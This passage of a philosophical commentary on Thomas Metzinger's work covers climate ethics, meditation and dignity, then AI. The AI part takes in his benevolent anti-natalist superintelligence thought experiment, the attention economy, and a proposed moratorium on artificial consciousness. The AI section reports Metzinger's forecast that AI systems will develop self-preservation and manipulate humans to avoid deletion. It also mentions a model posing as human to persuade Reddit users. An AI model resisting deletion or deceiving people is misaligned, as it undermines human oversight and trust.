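Little of this is specific to the climate. Fink (2018), in *The Concept of a Bewusstseinskultur*, had already described a Bewusstseinskultur as a way for a whole society to engage with the science of consciousness, with experiences themselves and with the growing power to manipulate them. Fink lists animal ethics and drug policy among the issues it affects. In the book, Metzinger suggests that there might one day be a driving license for LSD, but never one for heroin or cocaine, because almost everyone eventually loses control of those drugs. He also discusses meditation in schools, a new culture of dying, the attention economy and artificial consciousness.

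The last chapter connects this program to the climate through four criteria for a good culture of consciousness. Such a culture must help societies leave the growth model, and it must be scalable, so that it still works for a single person if nobody else is interested. It must let people keep their dignity even if the species fails. And it should give them a basis for developing new kinds of dignity, including one that doesn't depend on a sense of self.

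### Leaving the growth model

Metzinger uses "the growth model" to mean an economy that depends on continuous expansion. He wants rich countries to shrink their economies deliberately while material living standards in poor countries rise gently, perhaps with the help of reparations. According to Weichlein, he relies on the journalist Ulrike Herrmann for his doubts about "green growth". The raw materials for wind and solar power are getting scarcer, green energy is expensive, and rebound effects cancel much of the progress, as when people drive further because their cars use less fuel.

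More recent evidence weakens the claim about cost. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in 2025 that 91% of the new renewable power projects completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative, though this leaves out some storage and grid costs. The *Global Carbon Budget 2025* also counts 35 countries whose emissions fell significantly over the last decade while their economies grew.

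The better question is whether emissions can fall fast enough in a growing economy. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is Green Growth Happening?*, studied 11 rich countries that had grown while cutting emissions, including those from imported goods. At the rates these countries achieved between 2013 and 2019, they would need on average more than 220 years to cut their emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their fair share of what the world can still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. The second figure depends on a strict definition of fairness, an equal share for everyone on Earth, and both figures hold only if the 2013–2019 pace continues. But even under more generous assumptions, that pace was much too slow.

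Deliberately shrinking the economy has no comparable record. Savin and van den Bergh (2024), in *Reviewing Studies of Degrowth*, examined 561 studies and judged that almost 90% of them offered opinions rather than analysis. Metzinger's own distinction between what is physically possible and what is politically realistic also creates a problem for him, because if green growth is politically unrealistic, a voluntary fall in living standards looks even less realistic. He more or less agrees, saying in the interview that it is almost impossible in a democracy because nobody wants to give anything up.

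This is why he wants to raise what he calls the "phenomenological" standard of living, the quality of people's inner experience. Telling people to make do with less has never worked well, so he asks whether there could be something more beautiful and interesting than getting rich. If meditation and similar practices made a simpler life happier, people might choose it without feeling they were making a sacrifice.

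The idea is attractive but has little evidence behind it. *Meditating for the Planet* (Geiger et al., 2020) tested a mindfulness course designed with consumption in mind and found no direct effect on how sustainably people consumed. A course of some weeks is a weak test of the more demanding cultural change Metzinger has in mind, but many people who meditate daily still fly to retreats.

The second criterion protects the project against this kind of disappointment. Metzinger says that even if the majority isn't interested, a culture of consciousness could still help a minority stay sane, and perhaps lead to something new after a long phase of damage control. That is a reasonable hope, but a much smaller one than changing the economy, and achieving it wouldn't show that the larger plan can work.

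### Doing the right thing without hope

Metzinger says he leans toward utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. But a utilitarian who thinks her efforts will change nothing has little reason to continue. He notes in the interview that people already reason this way, and that some of them say they may as well fly now. So he adds ideas from other traditions. He takes from Kant the moral duty to be honest with oneself, and he also speaks of mental virtues and of self-compassion, which he associates with Asian philosophy. He wants people to act well for its own sake, whatever the results, as in the essay's principle of self-respect.

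Metzinger may be giving up on utilitarianism too early. If every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the harm, avoiding a tonne does a little good, whether or not the world meets its targets. A utilitarian has reason to stop trying only if her actions make no difference at all, and Metzinger hasn't shown that.

His reason for turning to duty is also awkward. He says that the crisis requires an ethics that will sustain us when the prospects are poor. But he criticizes calculated optimists for choosing an outlook because it keeps them going. He could answer that optimism is a belief about the future, which can be false, while a resolution to act decently isn't a belief about anything. I can resolve to keep a promise without predicting that it will do any good. This answer works for the resolution, but Metzinger also says that we *have* a duty, and he would need to support that claim. Weichlein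 asks a related question, which is how someone with such strict standards of evidence can claim knowledge of values.

Metzinger expects readers to accuse him of defending passivity, and he denies it at the start of the book. He wants a new cultural context so that people can do *more*, and he isn't telling anyone to withdraw from politics. When Schouwink raises the suspicion that meditation is just narcissistic self-improvement, Metzinger replies that a secular spirituality must now be thoroughly political. If a form of meditation doesn't help people stay politically active, he says, something is wrong with it. A good one would let a person say that things will probably go wrong globally, but not because she didn't try.

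His message may not affect people as he intends, and experiments on climate messages have given mixed results. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, found that good news about emissions made people less motivated to cut them, because they saw less risk. That finding supports Metzinger. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased online sharing of climate information the most. But none of the interventions increased effort on a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several reduced it.

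In a later experiment with about 31,000 Americans, Goldwert and colleagues (2025) compared 17 ways of encouraging people to speak up, donate or put pressure on politicians. The most reliable one told people that acting together works and feels good. Metzinger would welcome the claim that it feels good, but his forecast undercuts the claim that it works. None of these experiments tested his full message, which combines the bad news with a reason to act regardless, so the combination could still work better than the bad news alone.

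Religious people have long had a version of this reason, since many believe they should do right whatever the outcome. Weichlein regrets that Metzinger makes so little use of such religious resources. Metzinger mentions the pope twice, both times as an example of collective self-deception, although Pope Francis was calling for decisive climate action. In 2023 Francis told people to stop ridiculing the issue as merely "green" and said that radical climate groups were filling a gap left by society as a whole. Weichlein sees little difference between this appeal and Metzinger's own. Francis's appeal doesn't answer the charge that religious belief lacks evidence, but it does count against treating organized religion simply as a cause of the crisis. Metzinger also says that building a social network to carry the new culture matters most, and churches know how to build such networks.

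### Dignity without a self

For Kant, people have dignity as moral subjects, and they respect themselves by recognizing this. Metzinger worries that this may not be enough to support self-respect if our species turns out to be largely irrational and unethical. He proposes a further source, the "non-egoic" self-consciousness that some meditators report. He says people can't manufacture it, but they can discover it in meditation and then respect it in themselves and others. Someone who has discovered it might also find it easier to do the right thing, because she wouldn't need good results or the pleasant feeling of being effective.

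That last suggestion is plausible and testable. It is harder to see why the state should be a form of *dignity*. In lecture slides from 2025, Metzinger connects the two through the German word *Achtung*, which can mean respect, attention or alertness. Self-respect (*Selbstachtung*) would then include a wakefulness that knows itself. But sharing a word doesn't show that respect and alertness belong together, and a person can be wide awake and still behave without dignity.

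The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the essay. Metzinger's evidence in the book consists of people's reports, but in the essay he asked how anyone could remember a selfless state and concluded that we have "no reason to lend any credence to reports about such states". Hardcore Zen's blog post *The Ego Tunnel* quotes the passage at length. Lin (2021) traces the same challenge to works that Metzinger published in 2004 and 2018, so it was more than a passing remark.

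He can remove part of the contradiction. The essay was about losing *all* sense of self, while the book describes a state that still has a kind of self-awareness but no "I". Such states may also occur even if nobody can report them reliably. The philosophers Albert Newen and Raphaël Millière take roughly this view in a news item from Ruhr University Bochum. They accept that experiences without any facet of the self exist, partly because meditation changes brain activity considerably, but Newen doubts that people can remember them.

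The doubt about memory still matters for dignity. A climate campaigner who has just lost a vote isn't in a state of pure awareness, so the state can support her self-respect at that moment only if she remembers it or at least feels its effects. Her memory of it is the kind of report that Metzinger once told his readers not to believe. If she relies on the effects instead, meditation has made her calmer and more resilient, which is valuable but doesn't require a new concept of dignity.

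Schöllhorn-Gaar raises a different difficulty, mainly about the longer book, *The Elephant and the Blind*. On her reading, Metzinger wants to found a new culture on experiences of pure consciousness, which he understands as having no positive perceptual content, meaning that the person perceives nothing in particular. She asks whether these two ideas are compatible and concludes that the missing content is a lasting challenge for him. Lang and Viertbauer describe the problem as a tension between an empty state and the norms that a culture needs.

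It is a serious problem if "foundation" means justification. A culture of consciousness needs norms about which states to cultivate, how to treat animals and what to do about emissions, and an experience in which nothing in particular appears can't justify them. Metzinger could say that the experience only gives people strength, and that the norms come from ordinary ethical argument. This would fit his more guarded position in the short book. But then pure awareness would be one useful practice among others, and people who never experience it could build the same culture.

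## AI in Metzinger's argument, from 2017 to 2026

AI is a minor theme in both the essay and the book. No heading in the book's table of contents mentions it, and neither do the slides of Metzinger's 2025 lecture on Bewusstseinskultur. His interest in AI is much older than these works. At the end of 2025, he told Hiott in the podcast episode *Pure Consciousness with analytic philosopher Thomas Metzinger* that the first seminar he taught, in 1987, was about AI and philosophy. He said the largest room was full of students who didn't know what AI was but were sure that someone had to prevent it.

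Metzinger's main contributions on AI are a 2017 thought experiment and a 2021 call for a moratorium. Both are separate from the essay and the book but address the same concerns, self-deception and suffering.

### The benevolent superintelligence

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that surpasses humans at everything, including moral reasoning. It is altruistic and fully respects human values, so it has none of the conflicting goals that people usually fear in an advanced AI. It nevertheless arrives at anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad and that people should stop having children. (Anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone who already exists.) Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

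1. People value happiness in all sentient beings, and the system respects this value.
2. It finds that biological creatures almost never have a positive or even neutral balance of experience over their lives, and that evolved self-deception hides this from them.
3. Suffering isn't just the negative version of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. Most people accordingly think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. The system infers that people already rank preventing suffering above creating happiness, without being aware of it.
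4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. It would therefore be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist.

Metzinger says people can't accept this conclusion because of their "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to prolong their own existence, even when doing so is irrational. He considers it our deepest cognitive bias and links it to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. The superintelligence doesn't have this bias and would switch itself off if it saw good reasons to.

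Metzinger uses the scenario to test whether people can be honest about an unwelcome conclusion when they have no excuse for ignoring it, and he stresses that it is not a prediction. The system is benevolent and better informed than they are, so they can't dismiss its advice as hostile or stupid. To reject the conclusion, they have to find a faulty step in the argument; being horrified by it is not enough. Metzinger expects that humanity would fail the test and immediately declare war on the machine.

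Metzinger admits, however, that the argument's second step might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology. In his alternative "Scenario 2", the superintelligence helps people reach a selfless awareness beyond pleasure and pain. Even then, he adds, wild animals would go on suffering.

Metzinger offers little evidence that life is mostly bad. He mentions a hypothesis by the Swiss philosopher Bruno Contestabile that no world has a positive total of welfare, and suggests that existence bias makes ordinary surveys of happiness unreliable. This argument is risky because anyone who reports a happy life then counts as another example of the bias. The scenario stipulates that the superintelligence knows the balance is negative, but nobody in the real world knows this, and believing it on this evidence would violate Clifford's rule.

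In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor argues that the setup is question-begging, though Gloor thinks that existence bias is a useful concept and that reducing suffering may well matter more than creating happiness. Programmers would have to decide what "ethics" means before a machine could reason about it. If the machine learned people's values from their actual choices, it could never conclude that their wish to live was a bias, because those choices would be its standard. If it instead worked out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, the answer would depend on which of many possible ways it used to resolve their inconsistencies. Gloor also objects that the scenario counts only good and bad experiences and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

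Metzinger's view of ethics strengthens Gloor's main objection. Metzinger says that there are no moral facts, and that the superintelligence only tries to make our existing moral intuitions consistent. But if the wish to exist conflicts with the wish to avoid suffering, people can restore consistency by giving up either one, or by deciding that life is worth a certain amount of pain. A woman who remembers a miserable decade as a happy one is deceiving herself, but not if she remembers it accurately and is still glad to be alive, because a wish to live is not a belief and can't be false. The thought experiment is a good test of honesty about how much we suffer, but it can't show that wanting to live anyway is dishonest.

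Metzinger has since given another reason to distrust such a machine. In an interview with Stieler (2025), *Das ist sozusagen ein Bug in der Evolution* ("That's a bug in evolution, so to speak"), he says it seems almost certain to him that AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation. He reasons that a system has to exist to keep learning, and that even moderately intelligent systems will soon recognize this. They will then treat humans as both a resource and a risk, and will have to manipulate them to keep the resources coming and avoid deletion. He adds that this doesn't require consciousness or fear of death. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, makes the related point that people who expect a conscious AI to threaten humanity's existence are confusing consciousness with intelligence.

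A few months later, Metzinger told Hiott that a completely rational AI could *not* have a drive to survive. The two statements are compatible if the machine treats survival only as a means, protecting itself as long as it has something to learn and stopping when it has no further reason to exist. But a machine with even a temporary interest in managing humans is not the impartial adviser Metzinger described in 2017, and humans would have good reason to be suspicious if it recommended that they stop having children.

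In the interview with Stieler, Metzinger also accuses Silicon Valley of marketing AI together with the promise of immortality, which he calls "co-branding". The essay describes religion as a denial of death, and this accusation extends that account to the technology industry. When Stieler asks whether people can face death without denial, Metzinger replies that he hasn't managed to so far.

### Attention and engineered experience

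In the book, Metzinger discusses a more ordinary kind of AI, the self-learning algorithms behind social media. He describes an "attention extraction economy" in which companies use these algorithms to extract attention from human brains and turn it into money. Attention has become the scarce resource because information and entertainment are now free almost everywhere. He says it now matters who controls our attention, "ourselves or an American tech corporation", and no longer matters whether a human or a machine is the world champion at chess or Go.

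He thinks these companies are profiting from the destruction of mental autonomy, which citizens need to defend their democracies and face the planetary crisis. Losing this autonomy also affects intellectual honesty, which in the essay depends on controlling what one accepts as true. Someone who can't concentrate on an unwelcome fact for long is unlikely to draw the right conclusion from it. If so, honesty depends on laws and product design as well as character, and Metzinger asks whether some business models should be illegal.

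"Destruction" is probably too strong a word. People who scroll for an hour longer than they intended haven't necessarily lost the ability to stop, and Metzinger doesn't say how much of that ability people have lost. His concern is reasonable even if the average loss is small, because these products reach billions of people, including many voters.

He expects companies to go further and engineer experience itself, as AI merges with virtual reality, neurotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Virtual worlds would give people new places to have experiences together, but would most likely be controlled by businesses with no particular interest in their users' mental health. His idea of a driving license for LSD, but never for heroin or cocaine, suggests judging such technologies by whether users can stay in control. He suspects that with many future consciousness technologies they won't be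 able to. By this standard, an app designed to weaken users' control would be a poor candidate for a license, even though it is legal.

By the end of 2025 he was also worried about what people would believe. He told Hiott that photorealistic avatars could soon leave large parts of the population completely confused, and that language models already argue better than humans. As evidence, he recalled a test on the discussion site Reddit in which, by his account, a model posing as a human was six times as persuasive as the human participants. He wants philosophers to become a source people can trust, like good journalists. This is a modest remedy for such a large problem, and it depends on people still being able to tell who the philosophers are.

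### Artificial consciousness and the call for a moratorium

In the book's second chapter, Metzinger notes that experts now discuss artificial consciousness as plausible in the medium term. He gives this as one reason societies need an "ethics of consciousness", a branch of applied ethics for questions about experience itself.

Metzinger (2021) answers one of these questions himself in *Artificial suffering*, where he calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He proposes refining the ban as knowledge improves, so that governments could lift it early or extend it beyond 2050.

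Metzinger's argument rests on his theory of the self. In the 2017 essay, he defines the smallest unit of suffering as a moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. A machine with a conscious self-model could have such moments, and because software is easy to copy, one suffering system could quickly become a vast number.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument for a moratorium as unsound in its current form, because it rests on a category error. A practical objection is that there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so a ban on research that risks creating it could cover most advanced AI research or almost none, depending on which theory regulators believed.

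Theories of consciousness differ widely on whether AI could be conscious. The neuroscientist Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He therefore considers conscious AI unlikely along current lines, but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Metzinger, who has written a reply to Seth, told Hiott that he has always been a computational functionalist, meaning he thinks the right computations could produce a mind in any material. But he now sees some very good arguments on the other side, such as the possibility that no algorithm can capture certain processes in living cells, and he considers the question open. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) is similarly unconvinced, both by colleagues who say AI is obviously not conscious and by those who say it probably already is.

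A precautionary argument requires only a serious possibility of great harm, so uncertainty doesn't defeat it. *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot* (The Good Determinist, 2026) borrows the idea of existence bias to support the same caution. Beings who cling to their own existence may too readily assume that consciousness is good in itself, when its value depends on what the conscious being experiences. The blog advises against giving machines the functions that seem to come with consciousness in animals.

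Metzinger told Hiott that a convincing theory of suffering is a high priority, because nobody can minimize suffering without knowing what it is. But he has also said that colleagues have warned him that a precise theory would include a model someone could implement, and so might help to create the suffering machines he hopes to prevent.

### The pacing gap

AI is now a clear example of the pacing gap between new risks and society's response to them. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this task length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a binding treaty. The comparison is only illustrative,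 since METR doesn't measure weapons and arms control is slow even compared with other diplomacy.

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty, but they would have to do it together. According to FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a very similar statement the same day.

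### How much of the climate argument applies to AI

In the book, Metzinger connects AI with the climate in two short remarks. He lists AI, after nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, among the developments that might temporarily halt global warming, because it could bring "black swans", very unlikely events with serious consequences. He doesn't say what such an event would look like. He also warns that humanity is sleepwalking into the era of AI and non-biological consciousness, and that without a Bewusstseinskultur it hasn't the slightest chance of mastering this or any other current crisis. This is an exaggeration, because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without one.

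Comparing the two crises premise by premise goes beyond anything Metzinger claims, but it shows how far his case for pessimism can be extended.

Metzinger's harshest judgments about the climate depend on the premise that people have known the facts for decades. This is much less true of AI. People have long worried about it, but experts still disagree about whether machines can be conscious, so someone who doubts that AI can suffer isn't ignoring a settled fact. The charge of self-deception fits better where people admit a danger and carry on regardless. Even then they may not be lying to themselves, because a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be afraid to do it alone, just as governments are afraid to cut emissions alone.

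Inertia applies only partly to AI. AI has no equivalent to sea levels, which keep rising for centuries after emissions stabilize, and an operator can switch off a data center. Societies respond slowly to both AI and climate change, as the talks in Geneva show. The human mind also has trouble with both, but for partly different reasons. Global warming began almost invisibly, while AI is already part of everyday life and changes so fast that it is hard to keep up with.

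Metzinger's conclusion about the climate, that only damage control is left, doesn't carry over to AI. Carbon dioxide has been accumulating in the atmosphere since the Industrial Revolution, whereas nobody has shown that any machine suffers yet. His proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness also assumes that there is still time to prevent it. Some steps in AI would be irreversible, however. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall every copy. Creating machines that suffer would also be hard to undo, because deleting them might itself be wrong.
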